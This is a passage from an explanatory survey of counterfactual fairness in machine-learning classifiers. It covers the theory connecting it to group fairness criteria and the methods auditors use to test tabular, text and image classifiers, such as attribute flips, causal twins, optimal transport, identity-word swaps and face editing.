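Equal acceptance rates may also be the wrong thing to check. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, showed that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity under some causal structures and equalized odds under others. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, go further and claim an equivalence in each of three settings:

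- Under measurement error, counterfactual fairness matches demographic parity. Suppose race affects whether a crime leads to prosecution, but not who commits crimes. The recorded outcomes are then biased. The features that race does not affect still have the same distribution in every group, and so do predictions based on them.
- Under selection on the label, it matches equalized odds. Hospital records may include people with a disease more often than people without it, and wealthier people more often than poorer ones. Disease rates in the records can then differ between groups, and so can fair predictions. Among people with the same disease status, they do not.
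- Under selection on predictors, it matches calibration, which requires the outcome to be equally common in each group among people with the same prediction. A bank may have records only of people who became customers, which depended on both their finances and their group. Fair predictions can differ between groups because the customers' finances do, but the same prediction means the same risk of default.

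Checking the wrong criterion can mislead an auditor. Suppose a fair classifier flags 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, regardless of group. If half of the recorded patients in one group have the disease but only a fifth in the other, the classifier flags 45% of the first group and 24% of the second. It satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity.

Anthis and Veitch tested the theory on the Adult census data, using a simulated protected attribute and adding each type of bias artificially. The table gives the gap between groups under each criterion, in percentage points, for a counterfactually fair predictor.

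| Type of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Under 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, only the matching criterion is close to zero. But the researchers knew which bias they had added, while an auditor has to infer it from what they know about how the records were produced.

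The equivalences also depend on three strong assumptions. First, nothing may influence both the protected attribute and the other variables. Second, the link between the attribute and the outcome must be "purely spurious", which excludes cases where discrimination changes the outcome itself, such as when prejudiced employers cause loan defaults. Third, the causal graph must be faithful, meaning no effects cancel out exactly. R violates faithfulness because the people who would gain from being in group 1 exactly balance those who would lose.

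Faithfulness is easier to accept for an ordinary classifier than for one trained to satisfy parity. Exact cancellation would be a strange coincidence in an ordinary classifier, but training for equal rates may produce them by cancellation. Silva makes a similar point about predictors that achieve parity by offsetting one causal path with another. This is a problem for Anthis and Veitch's suggestion that developers could use group fairness tools to enforce counterfactual fairness. Matching rates also give an auditor weaker evidence of counterfactual fairness if the developer trained for them.

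### Accuracy in a different population

Anthis and Veitch also connect counterfactual fairness to robustness, which means staying accurate when the data distribution changes. In the hospital example, group membership helps predict disease within the records only because of how people got into them. A classifier that relies on group membership will be less accurate in a population where the disease is equally common in both groups.

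They prove that under certain conditions, the counterfactually fair predictor that is most accurate on the biased data is also the most accurate of all predictors, fair or unfair, in the unbiased population. This holds for selection on predictors, and for selection on the label if the outcome is equally common overall in both datasets. It isn't guaranteed for measurement error, because the training labels are wrong.

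In the Adult experiment with selection on the label, an ordinary predictor was more accurate than the fair one on the biased data (87.7% against 86.1%) but less accurate on the unbiased data (85.7% against 86.6%). With measurement error, the fair predictor was also more accurate on the unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%), although this was not guaranteed. With selection on predictors, the two were nearly equally accurate on both the biased and unbiased data.

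Robustness to distribution shift concerns average accuracy over a population and is measured without altering any input, whereas local robustness concerns all the small changes to one input. A classifier can have either property without the other. Q might stay accurate when the mix of applicants changes, but it would reject an applicant from group 0 with a score of 4.1 if they lost 0.2 points. A classifier that rejects everybody is locally robust at any radius, but it becomes less accurate if more of the applicants are qualified. Anthis and Veitch's theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a small perturbation would change someone's prediction.

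### Parity among similar people

Comparing groups can tell an auditor more if the comparison holds the right variable fixed. At Berkeley, the overall admission rates for men and women clearly differed. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) shows that counterfactual fairness would require equal overall rates if no hidden factor influences more than one of sex, department choice and admission. On that assumption, the process was counterfactually unfair. If we treat the effect of sex on department choice as acceptable, we still need to know whether sex also affects admission directly. Bhadane and colleagues consider four ways to define the absence of a direct effect and prove that, with no hidden factors, all four can be tested by checking whether men and women have equal admission rates within each department.

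The statistician William Kruskal objected to this test in the 1970s because an unrecorded factor might affect both the choice of department and admission. For example, if only exceptionally well-prepared women applied to the most selective departments, equal admission rates there could hide discrimination. Bhadane and colleagues allow for such a factor and derive a different test, based on inequalities that Pearl published in 1995.

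The variable to hold fixed may be hidden. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) study a setting where a student's features depend on their group, random noise and an ability V that is independent of the group. Assuming that the features and the group together determine V exactly, they prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same V. R fails this kind of condition, for example, because among applicants with U = 5 it accepts everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1.

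The result relies on an unusual kind of counterfactual twin. Pearl's method reuses all of a person's background factors, including their luck. Generali Lince and colleagues keep only V and draw the noise again, so a student whose homework suffered because of a distracting neighbor gets a twin who may not have had that neighbor. The twin is in effect a random member of the other group with the same V, so the test reduces to comparing groups. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, let the modeler choose how much the actual and counterfactual worlds share, from nothing to everything. Silva's ρ represents the same choice.

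In one simulation by Generali Lince and colleagues, a feature rises with ability in one group and falls with it in the other. A method that enforced overall parity removed the overall gap but left 25% of the original unfairness among people of equal ability. Their own method removed both but lost some accuracy.

On the law-school data, the answer depended on the estimate of V. With Kusner and colleagues' level 2 estimate of knowledge, enforcing overall parity removed 91% of the unfairness at fixed V. With a neural network's estimate, the same method made that unfairness almost 17 times as large as in the unadjusted model. An auditor who wants to compare people of equal ability therefore still has to defend a causal account of what ability is and how it affects the data.

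## How is a classifier tested on tabular data?

An auditor can test a classifier without seeing its formula, as long as they can run it on new records. The audit has four steps:

1. Choose the people. They are usually real records that the developer did not use for training, and the results describe only that population.
2. Build an altered version of each record with a different value of the protected attribute.
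3. Run the classifier on the original and on the altered version.
4. Summarize the differences, separately for each direction of change.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. There are several ways to build the altered record, and the same classifier can pass the test with one and fail it with another.

### Summarizing the differences

If the classifier returns a score, the auditor can report the mean score gap, which is the average of the altered record's score minus the original's. The auditor can also report the flip rate, which is the share of records whose predicted class changes. The flip rate doesn't show who gains and who loses, so Valério and colleagues report two switch rates. The positive switch rate is the share of people with a negative prediction whose altered record gets a positive one. The negative switch rate is the share of people with a positive prediction whose altered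 record gets a negative one.

Suppose again that U is 3, 4, 5 or 6, with a quarter of each group at each value. In group 0, P accepts only the people with U = 6. If everyone in group 0 had belonged to group 1, P would also have accepted those with U = 4 and U = 5, so the flip rate is 50%. The positive switch rate is 67%, because P would accept people at two of the three rejected values of U. The negative switch rate is 0, because no one P accepts in group 0 would be rejected in group 1. From group 1 to group 0, the positive rate is 0 and the negative rate is 67%.

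Opposite changes in decisions can cancel out in an average. Rule R from the previous section has a mean gap of zero in its decisions, but its flip rate and both switch rates are 100%.

### Attribute flips against causal twins

An attribute flip is the simplest way to alter a record because it changes only one field and needs no causal model. A classifier has attribute-flip invariance if no flip changes its prediction.

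For the applicant with A = 0 and X = 5, P passes the flip test and Q fails it, as they did when only the direct path was forbidden. The causal twin reverses both verdicts. The same thing happens across the whole population:

| Classifier | Altered record | Flip rate in group 0 | Flip rate in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Attribute flip | 0% | 0% |
| P | Causal twin | 50% | 50% |
| Q | Attribute flip | 50% | 25% |
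| Q | Causal twin | 0% | 0% |

A classifier can pass a flip test and still be counterfactually unfair, or fail it and still be counterfactually fair, because the test only measures whether the classifier uses the attribute's own field. Comparing a record with its twin measures the total effect of group membership on the decision, including any effect through other columns.

A flip suits an auditor who wants to check that a lender treats two otherwise identical applications alike, or who has decided that every indirect effect of group membership is legitimate. It is useless for a classifier that never receives the attribute, because that classifier passes automatically. An auditor who suspects that other features act as proxies for the attribute needs some kind of twin.

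*Fairness Invariants* (2026) describes an intermediate method, in which the tester flips the attribute and also updates the fields that depend on it. In a census record, for example, changing the sex might also change "husband" to "wife". A rule like this removes contradictions from the record, but it wouldn't add two points to a test score unless someone had specified that effect.

### Twins from a fitted causal model

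In the running example, the auditor knows that X = U + 2A. In practice, they have a table and a causal graph, and must estimate the equations. With the usual additive equations, they fit one for each descendant of the protected attribute, predicting it from its direct causes. Pearl's three steps then apply as before. The person's residuals (actual values minus predicted values) stand in for the background factors, and every column that is not a descendant keeps its value.

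The auditor has to recompute the descendants in causal order, because one may affect another. Suppose the institution also records an interview mark, which equals half the test score plus a residual. An applicant with a score of 5 and a mark of 4 has a residual of 1.5. Their twin has a score of 7, so the twin's mark is 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. If the auditor used the old score, the mark would wrongly stay at 4.

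The fitted equations can be wrong even if the graph is right. Suppose people in group 0 with U = 3 never apply. The average score is then 5 in group 0 and 6.5 in group 1, so a regression estimates the effect of membership as 1.5 points instead of 2. An applicant from group 0 with a score of 4 gets a fitted twin with a score of 5.5. Q accepts the applicant but rejects the twin, for which it computes 3.5, so a fair classifier appears unfair.

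Additive equations can also produce impossible records. They shift a column by the same amount for everyone whose group is changed in the same way. If the shift lowers prior convictions by one, a defendant with no convictions gets a twin with minus one. A yes-or-no column can end up at 0.9 unless the auditor rounds it.

Valério and colleagues used fitted twins to audit classifiers on COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida. They kept 6,150 defendants who identified as African-American or Caucasian and set aside 1,230 of them for the audit. They trained three standard classifiers on the rest to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The classifiers received each defendant's age, sex, juvenile offenses, prior convictions and the severity of the current charge, but not race.

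The researchers assumed that race, age and sex come before the other columns and do not affect one another. They then used an algorithm to propose causal graphs that fit the data, fitted linear equations to each graph, and averaged the results. A positive prediction here means "will reoffend", so a positive switch is bad for the defendant.

| Classifier | White defendants predicted not to reoffend who switch as Black | Black defendants predicted to reoffend who switch as white |
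|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% | 37.2% |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% | 28.2% |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 39.1% |

Flipping only race would have switched no predictions for any of the three classifiers. The switches come entirely from the other columns, such as prior convictions, which the fitted equations change along with race. Someone who accepts prior convictions as a legitimate route for the influence of race, as Nabi and Shpitser did in their COMPAS analysis, would therefore not count all of these switches as unfair. The published intervals are narrow (24.5% to 29.1% for the 26.5% figure, for example), but they reflect differences between the fitted models, not chance variation in which 1,230 defendants were in the test set.

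### Twins from matching the two groups

An auditor who doesn't trust any equation for the score can match ranks instead. The applicant's score of 5 is the third-lowest of the four score levels in group 0. The third-lowest level in group 1 is 7, which is the causal twin's score.

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of rank matching recovers the true counterfactual if each variable has a single background factor and strictly increases with it in every group. This assumption is weaker than additivity. If scores were U in group 0 and 2U in group 1, no constant shift would be correct, but rank matching would be. Rank matching fails if the order reverses between groups. Under the alternative model from the previous section, where X = 11 - U in group 1, the applicant's true twin has a score of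 6, but rank matching still returns 7.

The method still requires causal knowledge. Zhang and colleagues study programs that make repeated decisions, such as which patients get a call from a counselor each week. They match each week's values conditional on the previous week's counterfactual values, so they have to know the order in which the values arise. Rank matching also attributes every difference between the groups' distributions to group membership, so it fails in the same way as the regression if the weakest members of group 0 never apply.

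Optimal transport extends the idea to whole records. Given a sample from each group and a measure of distance between records, it pairs records across the groups to minimize the total distance. With one column and squared distance, this is the same as matching ranks. In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) used optimal transport to audit classifiers without a causal model. They found that a person's exact match changed drastically depending on who else was in the sample, so they trained a neural network to approximate the pairing. The network converts, for example, women's records into men's. They trained it against a second network that distinguishes converted records from real ones, with a penalty for large changes.

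The method was tested on a deliberately biased classifier, a rule built from a Chicago police program's records that labeled people as high-risk based on age and narcotics arrests, which are correlated with race. Of the 3,683 Black people the rule labeled high-risk, 1,290 had white counterparts it labeled low-risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it labeled low-risk, only 4 had white counterparts it labeled high-risk. Among the pairs with different labels, narcotics arrests differed more than any other feature, so the test also identified a feature behind the bias.

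Black and colleagues also prove that when the groups are equally large and the pairing is exact, equal numbers of people switch in each direction if and only if the classifier satisfies demographic parity. The separate counts for each direction therefore add information to a comparison of acceptance rates, but the net count does not. In a simulated hiring dataset, a classifier trained to equalize hiring rates accepted 30% of women and 27% of men. Among 10,000 women, 715 were rejected although their male counterparts were hired, and 1,215 were hired although their counterparts were rejected. The women who gained tended to have long hair, which the classifier was using as a proxy for sex.

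On the law-school data, Black and colleagues compared transport with causal twins built from Kusner and colleagues' model. A classifier predicted whether each student would finish in the top half on first-year grades. Its prediction changed for 811 Black students with the causal twins and 835 with the transported ones, always in the students' favor. The similar counts are encouraging, but some agreement was built in because the classifier used race as an input and both methods change the race field. The two groups of students also differed, since the transport group included more students with high grades and test scores.

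Transport can change features that group membership does not cause. In one of the Chicago tests, Black and colleagues matched only people whose true label was high-risk. The 629 white people in this category were all quite young, while the 5,335 Black people varied more in age. The map apparently matched some older Black people with younger white counterparts, whom the classifier labeled high-risk. A causal model would have kept age fixed, since race does not affect age.

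A related method uses a real person as the counterpart. Because a flipped record may describe a combination that hardly ever occurs, such as a race and a ZIP code in a segregated city, Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, match each loan applicant with the most financially similar member of the other group who has the same true outcome. They don't claim that the match is a causal counterfactual, and the kind of test depends on which columns are used for matching. If the admissions auditor matched on the test score, the applicant with a score of 5 would get a counterpart with a score of 5, and P and Q would receive the same verdicts as under an attribute flip.

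Matched people can differ for any reason in the features left out of the matching. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, Popoola and Sheppard matched applicants on seven of them. An ordinary neural network gave at least 24% of applicants a different prediction from their match's. Some of those differences in prediction may come from unmatched features that have nothing to do with gender.

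### Generated twins

Generative models learn what realistic records look like and can produce a new one with a chosen attribute value. A conditional variational autoencoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, called a code, and rebuilds the record from the code and the attribute value. To make a twin, the auditor encodes the original record and decodes it with the other attribute value. Dahal and Kacker (2026) point out in *TabChange* that the code still carries traces of the old value, which leads to unnecessary changes in the twin. A diffusion model adds noise to the record and then removes it using the new attribute value, but the noise also destroys some details specific to the person.

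TabChange first measures the mutual information between the protected attribute and every other column, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If no value exceeds 0.1, TabChange flips only the attribute. Otherwise, it trains an autoencoder against a second network, which is trained to predict the attribute from the autoencoder's code. The autoencoder learns to keep the attribute out of the code, so the decoder must get it from the value the auditor supplies.

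Dahal and Kacker compared the three methods on seven datasets. They counted a twin as natural if it obeyed rules about which values occur together, which they had extracted from the data, and they measured its distance from the original. For sex in the Adult census data, the results were:

| Method | Natural twins | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 100% | 3.47 |
| Diffusion | 82.8% | 3.87 |
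| TabChange | 99.8% | 2.75 |

TabChange had the largest share of twins that were both natural and the closest available in 8 of 11 comparisons. It did badly in some of the others. In the comparison for sex on a public health coverage dataset, its share was 1.5%, while the autoencoder's was 97.4%.

TabChange's threshold for flipping an attribute is questionable. In German Credit, sex has a mutual information of at most 0.04 with any other column, so TabChange flips it, but only 45% of the flipped records satisfied the rules, compared with 85% of the autoencoder's. TabChange also flips race in COMPAS, where the highest value is 0.02. Yet Valério and colleagues found switch rates of 26% to 42% on COMPAS data with classifiers that did not use race. A weak statistical link can still move many people across a classifier's decision threshold if it shifts everyone's score in the same direction.

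A more basic problem is that a twin can be natural and close to the original without being correct. In the admissions example, the flipped record with A = 1 and X = 5 is natural, because group 1 contains such applicants, and it is closer to the original than the causal twin with a score of 7. It would do better than the causal twin on both of Dahal and Kacker's measures, but under the causal model it describes someone with a lower U than the original applicant.

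### Searching for inputs that fail

Software engineers often aim instead to find inputs on which a program discriminates, as they would look for any other bug. They usually say a program discriminates on an input if flipping a protected attribute changes the output. Their papers often call the absence of such inputs "individual fairness", a term that elsewhere means that similar people get similar predictions.

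*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a tool that generates its own test cases. The tester lists the columns and their permitted values. Themis fills in records at random, changes the protected attribute in each, and estimates the share of possible inputs for which this changes the output. Galhotra and colleagues call this share the causal discrimination score. "Causal" here refers to the effect of the attribute field on the program's output, not the effect of group membership in the world.

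One study tested 20 classifiers trained on the Adult or German Credit datasets, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. One was a decision tree designed not to discriminate by gender. Its rates of favorable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing the gender field altered the prediction for 11.27% of inputs, and changing race altered it for 38.40%.

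Galhotra and colleagues also prove that the gap in group rates can never exceed the causal discrimination score when both are measured over all possible inputs. The bound does not cover the admissions example, where P accepts 25% of one group and 75% of the other but its decisions never change after a flip. Across all possible inputs, every applicant score is equally common in both groups, which is not true of real applicants. Galhotra and colleagues recommend measuring discrimination on realistic populations as well.

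Random testing is inefficient if the failures are concentrated in a small region. Aequitas, the tool introduced in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018), therefore searches in two phases. It first draws random inputs until some fail. If 1% of inputs fail, 459 draws give a 99% chance of finding at least one. Aequitas then makes small changes to the other columns of each failing input, typically adding or subtracting 1, and tests the flip again. Two of its three versions learn which changes tend to produce more failures.

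After finding Q's failing record with A = 0 and X = 5, a search could lower the score to 4 and find another. It would find no failing records for P, because P never uses A.

The second phase works because most classifiers are fairly robust. If small changes rarely alter the prediction for a record or for its flipped version, the neighbors of a failing record will usually fail too. Robustness here makes the unfairness easier to find but does not reduce it.

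Across six classifiers, up to 70% of the inputs that Aequitas generated were failures. This figure measures how well the search works rather than how common discrimination is, because the search concentrates on inputs near failures it has already found. Udeshi and colleagues estimate how common discrimination is from uniform random samples. Retraining on the failing inputs reduced the estimated share of failures by up to 94%.

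Later tools use gradients, which show how a neural network's output responds to small changes in each input. According to *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the tool ADF uses gradients to sample near the decision boundary, where changing a protected attribute is more likely to alter the prediction. *MAFT* (2024) estimates the gradients without access to the network's internals. It found almost 15 times as many failing inputs as Aequitas, but its results did not differ significantly from those of ADF or EIDIG, another gradient-based tool.

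These searches can produce records that describe no real person. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, give the example of a loan for a 10-year-old and argue that such inputs give a false estimate of a model's fairness. Their tool searches records produced by a generative model trained on real data. Compared with six earlier methods, it found on average about nine times as many failing inputs, and the distribution of those inputs was about 20% closer to that of the real data.

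Galhotra and colleagues warn of the opposite risk, that testing only realistic inputs can hide discrimination. Which risk matters more depends on the auditor's claim. One unrealistic input is enough to prove that a program sometimes uses the protected attribute, and a developer can use that finding to fix the program. A claim about how many applicants the program harms requires records that resemble the applicants. Starting from more realistic records does not fully solve this problem because, as Dahal and Kacker note, even tools that generate natural records produce the second record of each pair by simply flipping the protected attribute.

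## How is a classifier tested on text and images?

In a table, an auditor can flip the protected attribute by changing one entry. Text and images have no such entry, because the signs of a person's race or sex are spread across the words or pixels. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, point out that image datasets usually lack labels for protected attributes. Where labels exist, most record what annotators perceived, which may differ from how the people in the photos would describe themselves.

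Building a causal twin is even harder for text and images, because the auditor would need equations for how race or sex affects every word a person writes or every pixel of their photograph, and nobody has them. Auditors therefore edit the input according to a rule, such as replacing one word with another, changing the name on a résumé, or having a generative model redraw a face. The rule determines what changes and what stays the same, as the causal model does in the original definition.

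Most editing rules change an obvious sign of the attribute and leave everything else the same, so the edited inputs are closer to attribute flips than to causal twins. A classifier like P can therefore pass the test and still be counterfactually unfair.

### Swapping identity words

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) defines fairness using editing rules. It studies classifiers that estimate the probability that an online comment is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. One classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. Words like "gay" occur relatively often in toxic training comments, so classifiers learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

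The protected attribute here belongs to the people a comment mentions, who may have no connection to its author. Garg and colleagues stress that they change only the text, not anyone's identity. They therefore avoid the dispute over whether it makes sense to imagine the same person with a different race.

Let Φ(x) be the set of edited versions of a text x. A classifier f is counterfactually fair with respect to Φ, with tolerance ε, if

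|f(x) - f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x). Russell and colleagues used the same inequality for approximate fairness, but their x′ came from a causal model. Here it can come from any rule the auditor chooses.

Written this way, fairness is a kind of robustness, because the output must stay nearly constant over a set of altered inputs. Garg and colleagues describe their edited comments as a subset of adversarial examples. But the altered inputs come from a list of specific edits rather than a ball around the original, so there is no perturbation radius.

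Their own rule takes a list of identity words and, for each pair, replaces every occurrence of one word with the other. With 35 words on the list, a comment whose only identity word is "gay" has 34 edited versions. They call the resulting property counterfactual token fairness, where a token is a word or similar unit of text.

The rule is easy to apply but crude. A comment that contains no listed word has no edited versions, so every classifier passes the test on that comment. Some words have several meanings, so swapping "straight" in "a straight line" produces nonsense. The rule can also turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to church" without changing "church" to "synagogue".

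### Training a classifier to ignore the swap

Garg and colleagues compared three ways to make a toxicity classifier pass:

- Blindness replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder. The classifier can tell that a comment mentions an identity, but not which one.
- Counterfactual augmentation adds edited comments to the training data, each with the original comment's label.
- Counterfactual logit pairing penalizes differences during training. A logit is the classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability. For each training comment x, the method draws one edited version x′ and adds λ|g(x) - g(x′)| to the training loss, where g is the logit and λ is the weight of the penalty.

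They trained neural networks on a public dataset of 160,000 Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity words for the edits and holding out 12 others. They measured fairness on comments from another internet forum, where people mention identity groups more often. The token gap is the average absolute change in score when the auditor swaps identity words. They computed it for comments of at most ten tokens, where swaps are more likely to make sense. They also compared comments about different identity groups by the share of toxic comments caught (the true positive rate) and the share of non-toxic comments not flagged (the true negative rate).

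| Method | Token gap, training words | Token gap, held-out words | Group gap, true positives | Group gap, true negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
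| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

The token gaps in the table are for non-toxic comments. Blindness removes the gap for training words by construction, logit pairing with λ = 1 nearly removes it, and augmentation does little to reduce it.

None of the methods helped much with held-out words. Logit pairing with λ = 1 reduced the gap for these words only from 0.091 to 0.084. The networks' internal representations suggest that logit pairing trained the network to treat the listed words as near-synonyms, which would not help with words missing from the list. The average cosine similarity between identity words, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, rose from 0.25 under ordinary training to 0.87 with λ = 5.

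Overall accuracy on the Wikipedia comments looks unaffected, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. Identity words are rarer in these comments, though, so the AUC could miss changes in how the classifiers handle them. Among comments that mentioned identity groups, the classifiers with smaller token gaps were better at recognizing non-toxic comments and worse at catching toxic ones.

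A classifier can also pass the test with wrong scores. Blindness gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.61. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would label both sentences toxic, so it passes the swap test by making a new mistake about straight people. "Some people are Christian" scored only 0.16, because "Christian" was one of the held-out words. Logit pairing with λ = 5 gave all three sentences 0.14, which is much better, but both methods satisfy the definition of fairness equally well for "gay" and "straight".

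### Edits that should change the answer

Sometimes swapping the identity term should change the classifier's output. People use "That's so gay" as an insult, but rarely use "That's so straight" that way. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual, because the edited text deserves a different label from the original. A classifier that gives both sentences the same score is wrong about at least one of them, and if it misses the insult, it fails the group the test was meant to protect.

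To see how this affected detection in practice, they compared a classifier trained with logit pairing at λ = 5 and an ordinary one on test comments that contained identity words. The paired classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught. One of the researchers read them and judged that 27 had asymmetric counterfactuals. The paired classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the ordinary one had missed, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals. Asymmetry therefore accounts for about a third of the new misses. The other 56 may have been missed because identity words helped predict toxicity in this data, even though relying on them was unfair.

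The group comparisons are also mixed. With λ = 1, the classifier treated groups more equally on innocent comments, where the gap in true negative rates fell from 0.084 to 0.039, but less equally on abusive ones, where the gap in true positive rates grew from 0.082 to 0.104. Setting λ to 0.05 halved the token gap and slightly reduced both group gaps, so a developer who can tolerate some sensitivity to identity words may prefer it.

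One remedy is to leave asymmetric pairs out of Φ, but someone has to identify them. Garg and colleagues tried to avoid that work by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments. They reasoned that if a comment is toxic only because it attacks a particular group, most swaps will make it harmless, so asymmetry should arise mainly when the original is toxic. The shortcut failed because the network learned from the non-toxic comments to represent identity words alike everywhere, and the token gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The shortcut also misses cases like "black power", which may be non-toxic until an edit turns it into "white power".

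As with the permitted paths in path-specific fairness, a person has to decide when group membership may affect the answer.

### Richer edits and the trouble with templates

To change a woman in a text into a man, an auditor has to edit her name and every pronoun that refers to her. Word lists handle this badly, partly because "her" can become either "his" or "him". *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) describes a language model trained for the task. Given a text, a word to change and a target attribute, the model finds the other words that refer to the same person and rewrites them too. It consistently beat rule-based systems on examples annotated by people.

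A fluent rewrite can still leave other signs of identity in the text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one study in which language models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone, and another in which the prose of résumés still revealed applicants' demographics after identifying details were removed. An auditor who changes only names and pronouns leaves these cues unchanged and will not detect how they affect a model's output.

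Auditors often avoid messy real text by using templates, such as "The situation makes him feel angry", in which they can replace "him" with "her" or a name. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much the results depend on the wording. They took seven templates for sentiment classifiers and reworded them in 40 ways that kept roughly the same meaning. For each version, they checked whether a classifier built on the 2019 language model RoBERTa scored male and female sentences differently on average.

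The conclusion changed for 13 of the 40 rewordings. Nine lost a significant difference in favor of men, three gained one, and one reversed direction. A small change in the numbers can make a result lose statistical significance, so the 13 changes somewhat exaggerate how unstable the bias itself was. The results varied more when the researchers asked which traits the model associated with men. The model associated 22% of positive traits more with men than with women with the template "is", 67% with "was", and 6% with "can be described as".

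Seshadri and colleagues found similar problems with toxicity templates like those in Garg and colleagues' synthetic test. Rewording the templates more than doubled one measure of inequality between identity groups, based on missed toxic sentences, and reduced another, based on false alarms, by a quarter. The choice of text also affected Garg and colleagues' results. Augmentation slightly reduced the token gap on real non-toxic comments but raised it from 0.180 to 0.226 on non-toxic template sentences. An auditor who uses templates should test many wordings and check how much harmless rewording alone changes the score.

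### Editing a face

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, developed an image version of the word swap. It uses a generator, a network that turns a numerical code into a realistic face. The audit works as follows:

1. Collect the codes of faces with an attribute, such as heavy makeup, and of faces without it.
2. Fit a linear boundary between the two sets of codes. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the attribute's direction.
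3. Move a face's code along that direction and generate the new face.
4. Run the classifier on both faces and compare the results.

Researchers audited a classifier that detects smiles by using a generator to edit images of faces. Some predictions flipped after an edit even though the mouth looked nearly identical in both images. The edits often changed more than one feature. Adding or removing makeup could also change a person's hair or beard, because these features go together in the celebrity photos the researchers used to train the generator. If a prediction flips after such an edit, the auditor can't tell which change caused it.

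This problem, known as entanglement, arises because the generator learns which features occur together, not which ones cause others. Denton and colleagues note that makeup does not cause changes to hair, even if the generator changes both together. They also chose not to edit faces along the dataset's "Male" label because the edits would combine stereotypes about how men look.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, 2020) found that shortening the hair of a generated face also made it look more masculine. They removed this visible side effect by making the direction of the edit perpendicular to the directions for other attributes. They also paid people to label every generated face for gender, skin tone, hair length, age and other features, and used these labels instead of assuming that each edit had worked.

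The extra control changed the findings about gender classifiers. On ordinary photos of members of parliament, the classifiers made by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. On the matched faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, but women with shorter hair had higher error rates. Almost no light-skinned women in the ordinary photos had short hair, so skin tone was partly confounded with hair length.

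Whether a change of hair is a mistake depends on the causal question. More women than men wear their hair long by convention, so in a causal model of people, hair length could be a descendant of sex, and a person's counterfactual twin might have different hair. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, instead treat sex as a set of visible physical characteristics, such as facial hair and jawline. On this view, those characteristics do not affect hair length, so the edited photo should keep the original hair length. A few researchers state such assumptions explicitly. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) combines an image generator with a structural causal model of the attributes in a face, and reports that a classifier of attractiveness was biased with respect to pale skin but not with respect to wearing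 a necklace.

Jung and colleagues used a text-guided image editor to change the apparent sex of people in 720 celebrity photos. They kept the 230 pairs of original and edited photos that at least three of five annotators approved, so the results only describe faces that the software can edit well. The editor also tended to remove makeup when it made a face less feminine. The researchers chose not to reject pairs for that reason, so the change in makeup could have caused some of the changes in the classifier's predictions.

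The researchers tested classifiers that predict whether a person in a photo has blond hair. One was trained with a pairing penalty, similar to logit pairing, that pushes the network to represent a photo and its edited version alike. The researchers also edited hair length separately to see how much each classifier relied on it. The group gap in the table is the largest difference between men's and women's error rates, in percentage points.

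| Training | Flip rate, sex edited | Flip rate, hair length edited | Group gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26% | 15.27% | 47.1 | 95.5% |
| Pairing | 2.53% | 20.37% | 51.0 | 94.1% |
| Pairing with a teacher | 4.44% | 10.85% | 13.2 | 93.1% |

Pairing cut the flip rate for sex by three quarters but made the classifier more sensitive to hair length and slightly widened the group gap. Jung and colleagues suggest that sex and hair length are both easy shortcuts for predicting hair color, so a network that can't use one relies more on the other. An auditor who edited only sex would see a large improvement and miss the other two changes. The third method trains the network to match the average of an ordinary classifier's representations of the two photos. It reduced all three measures of unfairness but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

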